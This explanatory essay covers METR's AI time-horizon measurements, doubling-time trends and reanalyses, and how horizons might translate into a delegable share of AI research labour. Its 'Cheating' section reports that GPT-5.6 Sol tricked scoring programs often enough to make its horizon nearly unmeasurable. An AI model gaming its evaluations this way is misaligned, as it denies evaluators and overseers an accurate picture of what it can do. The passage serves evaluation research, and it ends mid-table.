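# From AI agents' time horizons to the share of AI research work they can take over

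## What a time horizon measures and what a delegable share is

AI agents are language models that can use tools to run commands and write code, then read the results and choose the next step. A time horizon measures how capable an agent is by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They did the work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are. The horizon of the best available agents has been doubling every few months.

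Time horizons matter most for judging whether agents could take over AI research. Companies improve their models with computing power, data and the labour of researchers and engineers. If agents can replace the labour, progress could become very fast. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, names this as METR's main concern in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A horizon is a length of time, so it does not directly measure how much of the work agents can take over. A forecast of research automation needs that share, here called the delegable share, and then a rate of progress.

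### How METR obtains a horizon

METR starts from a fixed set of test tasks, the task suite. The 2025 paper used 170 of them: 66 single-step questions that take a person seconds (such as which of four files probably contains a password), 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning engineering problems that take eight hours each. A typical mid-range task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to infer the rules from. A program scores every answer. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians.

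METR measures the human time of a task by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do it. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

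People's failed attempts at a task do not count toward its time rating. Kwa and colleagues explain that many people failed for reasons that had little to do with difficulty, and that the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to the next task. As a result, a task that half the people fail can get the same rating as one that everybody finishes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and got horizons 28–47% longer.

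The agents attempt the same tasks, each of them several times over (about eight runs per task in the original study, six now), and every run counts as a success or a failure. METR also looks for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to that decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

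Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half for any β. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

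Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours. For the slope, take 0.6, the rough average on METR's original suite according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A one-hour task lies three doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)), or 86%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
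|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at eight hours. It still completes almost a quarter of the tasks that are four times as long.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which in this example is about 97 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The ratio is similar for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, the latter as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A slope of 0.6 would predict an 80% horizon of 28 minutes.

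Nguyen and Fithian state the definition in general form. For a given population of tasks, the success curve gives an agent's average chance of success over all tasks of a given length, and the horizon at success rate q is the length at which the curve passes through q. A horizon is therefore always relative to a population of tasks, and the same agent can have different horizons on different populations.

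### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, defines the time horizon in a January 2026 note for METR as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial means one step after another, each depending on the last. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person writes by trial and error.

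METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish within the hour. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Anyone who applies time horizons to research has to divide the research by the same rule, and a month-long project may turn out to be one long task or two hundred short ones.

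A time horizon also doesn't guarantee success on every shorter task. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the range around its horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, and its results varied from run to run on the rest. So a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and much less its luck on any one of them. Managers who know which third the agent always completes can delegate those tasks with confidence. Otherwise, they will get useless work back from the third it always fails, however often it tries.

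The human times in METR's definition come from professionals who don't know the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from METR's own code to both the staff who maintained it and contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One error took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The sample is tiny, but if the ratio is close to typical, ten minutes of an experienced researcher's day could correspond to between 50 minutes and three hours on METR's scale, and a conversion that treats the two as equal will overstate what agents can do.

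METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found similar horizons for mathematics but, by Kwa's summary, horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. AI research resembles METR's tasks more than most work does, which is one reason it is worth trying to convert time horizons into a delegable share. Even for AI research, the task suite is nearing the limit of what it can measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

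### The delegable share

The delegable share is the fraction of current human research hours spent on tasks that agents can complete well enough for people to hand them over. Counting hours rather than tasks makes a large difference. If a researcher's 40-hour week consists of twenty quarter-hour jobs, five one-hour jobs and 30 hours on a single hard problem, an agent that can do everything up to an hour covers 25 of the 26 tasks (96%) but only 10 of the 40 hours (25%). The share of hours is the better guide to how much labour the agent frees, because short tasks are numerous but take little time each.

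*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI research, uses this weighting. A task that takes T hours counts as T units of research input, F(T) is the fraction of all hours in tasks no longer than T, and the automated share is F at the agent's horizon. In the model, an agent succeeds at every task shorter than its horizon and fails at every longer one. The table above shows how far this is from the measured curve, and much of the later difficulty comes from that gap.

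In the definition, "present" work means the work as people did it before handing any of it to agents. Once agents take over the short jobs, people spend their time on longer ones, so a share of the work people are then doing could stay low however much had moved to agents. The definition also describes what agents could take on, which may be more than a laboratory has given them.

The direct way to find the share would be to list the tasks of AI research and check whether agents can take over each one, but no complete public list exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but, as Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the share indirectly, from time horizons and task lengths.

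### Labour speedup and progress speedup

"Research speedup" can mean two things. Labour speedup is how many times as much research work the same staff gets done with AI as without it. If 100 people with agents do work that would otherwise take 200 people, the labour speedup is 2. Progress speedup is how many times as fast AI capabilities improve as they would without AI's help. If models gain in eight months what they would otherwise have gained in twelve, the progress speedup is 1.5.

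The two can diverge because labour is only one of the inputs. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a staff that thinks up twice as many experiments still has the same number of chips to run them on. In the AXRP interview, Rein grants that computing power and data might still limit progress even with several orders of magnitude more research talent. Tadepalli's equations include further losses, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work and each new idea is harder to find than the last.

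Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and he attributes part of the recent faster progress to improvements having become easier to find, rather than to more effort. Faster progress alone is therefore weak evidence of a labour speedup, and even a large labour speedup does not guarantee faster progress.

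### The chain from horizon to speedup

To estimate the delegable share, an analyst compares the time horizon of the best agents, projected forward if the question is about a future year, with the duration distribution, which describes how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. In the imaginary week above, which is a very crude distribution, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would cover the 10 hours of short jobs, or 25%, if a 50% chance of success were good enough. The analyst then applies a reliability threshold, the success rate an agent must reach before people will give it a kind of task. At 90%, the fitted curve allows only tasks of up to 38 minutes, so the one-hour jobs drop out and the figure halves to 12.5%. The analyst also corrects for messiness, since real research has unclear goals, missing context and no automatic scoring, and agents do worse under such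 conditions. The result is the delegable share. A model of how freed hours turn into additional research then gives the labour speedup, and a further model that includes computing power gives the progress speedup.

The horizon itself is not the limit of what people can hand over, though they often skip the middle of this chain and read it that way. Kwa warned in his note for METR that an agent may have a 50% horizon of X hours, but this "does not mean we can delegate tasks under X hours to AIs." He notes that certain tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and take up more of a person's time with each failure. Calculating a speedup would also require measuring how long people spend prompting agents, waiting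 for them and checking their work.

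## How fast time horizons are growing and how well they are known

The chain from horizon to speedup starts with METR's trend, which supplies two numbers. The level is the length of the best horizon today. The slope is how fast that horizon grows, usually given as a doubling time. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a given horizon is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

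An error in the current horizon changes this wait by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time changes it more the further away the target is. Suppose the current horizon is 10 hours, the target is 160 hours and the doubling time is four months. The target is four doublings away, so the wait is 16 months. If the current horizon is really 5 hours, the wait is one doubling longer, or 20 months, and the error would still be four months for a target ten times as long. If the doubling time is really eight months, the wait doubles to 32 months. A forecast for several years ahead therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, while a judgment about what agents can take over this year depends on the current horizon.

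### Estimates of the doubling time

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released over the following months exceeded that trend. In August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, to a horizon of perhaps eight hours by that summer, but that jump did not happen.

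In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks came from a collection that METR already had and had since put through its quality checks. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that an agent could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and new software, each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between the two.

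On the new suite, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days, the same as on the old suite with the newer models included. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines start from the same three points. For the period since 2023, where METR had results from both suites, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. For the period since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one.

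The trend got steeper because the measured horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. METR attributes this to the added tasks, which come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The 95% intervals for the two post-2023 figures overlap, but METR points out that those intervals describe the spread expected from entirely new sets of tasks, and these two suites share most of their tasks. So a change of about a fifth in the measured doubling time came largely from the choice of tasks.

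The latest estimate comes from METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, which introduced another set of tasks, TH2. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The best horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

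| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, original suite | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
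| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, TH2 | recent models | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The yearly growth in the last column shows the differences more clearly than the doubling times do. Revising the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 triples the growth in a year.

Judging by horizons alone, growth seems to have sped up once, in 2023 or 2024, and then continued at a doubling every three to four and a half months. The January doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days don't by themselves show that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because they come from three fits to overlapping data, each with a later start. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. November's doubling time is longer than 89 days and a little shorter than 131.

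Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also found a clear acceleration in several of the four indicators of AI capability it examined, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR's suites consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers. The open-ended tasks in the November update, on which models did worse than people, are a first attempt to measure other kinds of work.

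### The latest horizons

The table gives 50% horizons on Time Horizon 1.1. The GPT models and o3 are OpenAI's, the Claude models Anthropic's.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
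| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and more than three and a half hours on this one. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for models it measured earlier can differ slightly from those it published in January.

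The newest models are beyond the range of this suite. Faisal relays reporting by The Information that on the November tasks the best of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is three and a half doublings above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Those doublings took at most 15 months in total, or 4.3 months each. This agrees fairly well with METR's slope, but it is only a rough check because the two figures come from different suites.

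### Why the levels are uncertain

The intervals widen sharply toward the bottom of the table. In January, METR narrowed them by doubling the number of long tasks, which cut the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was more than five times its central estimate.

A shortage of long tasks is the main cause. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February 2026 that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The longest took about 30 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its estimate depends on the few longest ones. Fixing or breaking a few of these can move the whole curve. METR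 added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, together with the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Running the agents more often on the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The result of one run usually predicts the others, so six runs on one long task provide far less information than one run on each of six different long tasks.

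The human times for the long tasks are also mostly estimates. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. Even if an agent's record on these tasks is clear, its horizon could be off by a large factor if the estimates are wrong. The November suite has more long tasks, but their human times are estimates too.

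Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the effect of both problems in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She does not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally, and says it has become very hard to tell apart models of different ability in this range. Despite the wide error bars, she concluded from the estimate that her January forecast had been too cautious. She had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of her central forecast within weeks, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours.

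#### Cheating

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent tricked the scoring program. This rule hardly mattered while cheating was rare, but in June 2026 it made one model's time horizon almost impossible to estimate.

The model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a second version called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that the horizon was about 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Opus 4.6's, when the cheating runs were counted as failures. When those runs were counted as successes, the horizon was more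 than 270 hours, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A third way of treating the runs gave 71 hours. Tabbit (2026) lists the interval for this estimate as 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings that is due entirely to a scoring rule. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is equivalent to over 16 months of progress.

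Counting cheating as success and counting it as failure are both poor ways to measure ability, because an agent that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to finish it honestly. For estimating the delegable share, the stricter rule of counting cheating as failure makes more sense, since a researcher who gets back a result that merely passes the test still has the job to do. But this rule measures the agent's conduct as well as its skill, and better training or supervision could change that conduct quickly. If the next model cheated much less, its horizon could jump without any gain in skill.

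### Two reanalyses of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the success curve's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they instead fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. In a second version, they also estimated each task's own difficulty from how all the models did on it, as in item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind school and aptitude tests.

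They fitted their curves and a standard version of METR's on four fifths of the task families (groups of closely related tasks), then predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both of their versions predicted better than METR's on all 12 measures. The spline is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an agent than a two-minute one. Outside this range, difficulty rises with the time humans need roughly as METR assumes.

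As a result, the same proportional increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, have substantially different horizons under the new curves, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

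The trend is little affected by this. For the strongest models, whose horizons are far above the flat stretch, the new and old curves nearly coincide. The item-response version also gives each model an ability score without using human task times, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR fits a straight line to a model's results across the whole suite, so a flat stretch of a few minutes cannot distort the fit much. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they conclude that METR's numbers may track general ability on the suite more closely than they track the length of task an agent can do.

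In a reanalysis dated November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler tested a different weak point, the estimates of how long each task takes a human. METR treats these times as known, even when they rest on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler replaced them with ranges that reflect how few people attempted each task, how many failed, and whether anyone succeeded, then recalculated the horizons and the doubling time with this uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

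The slope of the trend is more reliable than its level because an error that changes all task times by the same factor doesn't affect the slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for tasks it lists at 32 hours. If the horizon seems to have grown from one hour to 32, which is five doublings, it has really grown from one hour to 16, which is four. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 4.5 months.

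ErnestScribbler names one error of this kind that the public data cannot rule out. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the times for easy ones, and the true growth is faster than METR's figure. The true growth could instead be slower if the experts who guessed the times for long tasks guessed too high. The under-10% result covers only the variations ErnestScribbler could run, which include neither of these biases.

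### Where the trend could go from here

At the start of 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon was 7.4 doublings away and, at seven months per doubling, would have arrived in the spring of 2029. Starting from about 40 hours in November 2026, a one-month horizon is two doublings away and, at 3.6 months per doubling, would arrive in July 2027. The expected date is now nearly two years earlier, partly because the doubling time is shorter and partly because horizons have already grown faster than the old doubling time implied.

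This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and METR has some evidence for this. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR has not used an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show where the ceiling would be.

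The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. One argument for this is that longer tasks may eventually stop requiring new skills, since someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a twelve-month one. Another is that better agents speed up the research that produces their successors. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Such a model makes sense only if agents can eventually do any task a person can, however long.

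Parker Whitfill and co-authors expect slower growth instead, because horizons have risen alongside the computing power that companies use, and companies may not be able to keep adding computing power at the present rate. In the simplest version of the argument, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the doubling time would double from 3.6 months to 7.2.

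The next table applies the three forms to a starting point of 40 hours in November 2026. The 10% and the immediate halving are illustrative, and a year of work counts as 2,000 hours.

| Assumption | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| Computing power grows half as fast from now on | February 2028 | April 2030 |

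Whether the doublings speed up hardly affects the date of the one-month horizon, because it is only two doublings away. An error in the starting level matters more. If the true level is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, the date under constant doubling moves to February or November 2027, respectively. These dates are for a 50% horizon. A one-month horizon at 80% would come about eight months later at the present pace, because the horizon would first have to grow about fivefold. The assumed growth pattern matters much more for the one-year horizon, where the earliest and latest dates are two years apart.

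The record so far does not settle which form is right. *AI 2027* included an accelerating curve for the 80% horizon that reached four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve, since the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. The 80% horizon almost certainly didn't reach four hours by then, because even the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the end of the year, was only a little over five hours. This counts against that curve, but a gentler acceleration that started later could still fit. Jonas Moss concluded in a February 2026 analysis that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

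Newer evidence for acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI). METR found that capabilities inside the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It measured them with a general index of benchmark results rather than time horizons. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. METR's public horizon chart leaves those out, so a steady public trend is compatible with a faster one inside the company.

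Outsiders will find it hard to judge how far to rely on this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from the assumption that the acceleration feeds on itself and gets superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. It requires the speedup to keep compounding, which Whitfill and co-authors would doubt if computing power fell behind.

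Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to extending METR's trend at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares projections of the trend with OpenAI's figures for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. He finds that the length of task the agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If he is right, the doubling time is shorter on METR's suite than in real research, so forecasts for research that use METR's figure would give too early a date, even if that figure is accurate for the suite.

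Every projection to month-long or year-long horizons also assumes that METR's scale remains meaningful for tasks longer than those it now includes. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect this. Difficulty could level off again above 30 hours, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and a small gain in ability would then lengthen horizons sharply. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, in which case the same gain would barely lengthen them.

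## How long research tasks are

The second input to the delegable share, the duration distribution of research hours, has been measured much less well than the time horizon. METR has run dozens of models through its task suite, but outsiders have no comparable record of how long tasks inside an AI laboratory are. For the duration distribution in his economic model, Tadepalli had to use three collections of tasks that others had compiled for other purposes.

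### Counting tasks and counting hours

Suppose a small research team works 400 hours in a month and logs every task.

| Length of task | Number of tasks | Hours | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 120 | 60 | 69% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 40 | 80 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 10 | 100 | 6% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 4 | 160 | 2% | 40% |

The median task takes half an hour, but tasks of more than four hours take up 65% of the team's working time. These longer tasks, which take ten or forty hours each, make up 8% of the list.

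Missing records also distort the estimate more when the missing tasks are long. If the team forgets to log one of its 40-hour tasks, the list loses one of its 174 entries but a tenth of its hours, and the share of hours in the longest tasks drops from 40% to 33%. Forgetting a half-hour task has almost no effect. An estimate based on hours therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks, which are the hardest to collect and time.

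### Three collections of tasks

The table gives the task lengths that Tadepalli reports. He lists the developer study twice because the developers forecast each job's length before starting it.

| Collection | Tasks | Median | Middle half | Longest | Hours in tasks over 4 h | Hours in tasks over 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks with measured times | 96 | 0.4 h | 0.1–1.3 h | 18.5 h | 74% | 37% |
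| Developer study, actual times | 246 | 1.2 h | 0.7–2.2 h | 10 h | 32% | 10% |
| Developer study, forecast times | 246 | 1.5 h | 1–2.5 h | 6 h | 9% | 0% |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 4 h | 2–8 h | 605 h | not available | not available |

#### METR's own tasks

The 96 METR tasks come from the January 2026 suite. Tadepalli left out 66 one-step actions that take seconds, which METR staff had timed under different rules, and another 66 tasks for which METR had only an estimate. Nearly all of the 96 belong to HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A few are machine-learning engineering problems from RE-Bench, which gives people eight hours for each. Only 15 of the 96 take more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the total hours.

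METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest at a task. METR says this pushes the measured times toward the lower limit of what people need. A more serious problem for the duration distribution is that a task has a measured time only if someone completed it, and 79 of HCAST's 189 tasks had no successful attempt. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of tasks of eight hours or more with measured times fell from six to five when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026. Most of METR's longest tasks are therefore missing from Tadepalli's sample.

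#### The developer study

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment to measure how AI tools affect experienced programmers' speed. Sixteen developers listed real issues (requested fixes or improvements) from open-source projects they had typically worked on for about five years. The projects averaged ten years of age and 1.1 million lines of code. A coin flip determined whether a developer could use AI on each issue, and the developers reported their own working times. Tadepalli combines the times from both groups of issues, so about half are for work in which people could use AI tools.

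These were real jobs, so in that respect they are better evidence than test tasks. But METR asked for issues that would take no more than two hours and told the developers to split longer ones, so the study can't show how much of their work consisted of long tasks. Even so, 68 of the 246 issues took more than two hours, and one took ten.

The developers forecast that 9% of their hours would go into issues longer than four hours, but the actual figure was 32%. Their median forecast was slightly too high, so they were not generally too optimistic, but they failed to foresee the minority of issues that would drag on. A laboratory that asked its researchers to estimate the lengths of upcoming tasks could likewise miss many of the long ones.

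METR later ran a larger study with 57 developers. Tadepalli does not use it because METR says the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and their time reports were unreliable.

#### GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and reported how long each takes in real life, and other people from the same occupation checked the figures. The longest task takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

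Few of these tasks resemble AI research, and Tadepalli uses them as an outside view of how work in general divides into long and short tasks. OpenAI has published the quartiles and maximum of the task times but not each task's time, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate what share of the total hours comes from tasks longer than four or eight hours.

### The long end of the distribution

Horizons have now passed the longest measured task in Tadepalli's METR sample, so an analyst has to guess how the distribution continues. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, a pattern that economists often use for wealth and city sizes. Above some cut-off length c, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is

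S(T) = S(c) × (T / c)^(−k)

Here S(c) is the share of hours in tasks longer than the cut-off, and k is the tail index. Every doubling of T multiplies the share by 2^(−k), however long the tasks already are. If k is 1, half of the hours above four hours are also above eight, and half of those are above 16. A small k means that very long tasks hold much of the work:

| k | Share left after each doubling of length | Share in tasks over ten times the cut-off |
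|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.31 | 40% | 5% |
| 1.87 | 27% | 1% |

Both shares are fractions of the hours above the cut-off. With a cut-off of four hours, the last column gives the share of those hours in tasks longer than 40 hours, a full working week. That share ranges from almost a third to almost nothing.

To estimate k, Tadepalli uses a version of the Hill estimator, a standard method for measuring tails, in which each task counts in proportion to its length:

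k = Σ x / Σ (x · ln(x / c))

The sums run over all tasks longer than the cut-off c, and x is the length of a task. To estimate k, the method takes the natural logarithm of x/c for each task, averages these logarithms weighted by hours, and divides one by the average. If most of the hours are in tasks much longer than the cut-off, the average is large and k is small.

The invented team has ten 10-hour tasks and four 40-hour tasks above a cut-off of four hours. The 10-hour tasks total 100 hours, and each is 2.5 times the cut-off, a ratio whose logarithm is 0.92. The 40-hour tasks total 160 hours, and each is ten times the cut-off, a ratio whose logarithm is 2.30. The average logarithm, weighted by hours, is 1.77, so k is 1 / 1.77, or 0.57.

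#### How the cut-off changes the estimate

Tadepalli's main estimate of k is 1.31, from the 15 METR tasks that take more than four hours. He chose four hours because it is well above the length of most tasks in the suite, three quarters of which take less than 1.3 hours, but below RE-Bench's eight-hour limit. As a check, he fitted a straight line to the same tail on logarithmic scales and got 1.29. In his simulations, he varies k from 0.52, the METR estimate with a one-hour cut-off, to 1.87, the estimate from the developer study with a four-hour cut-off.

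In a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same at every cut-off. In both collections it more than doubles as the cut-off rises from one hour to four:

| Collection | Cut-off | Tasks above it | Tadepalli's k | k if hours do not thin out before the longest task |
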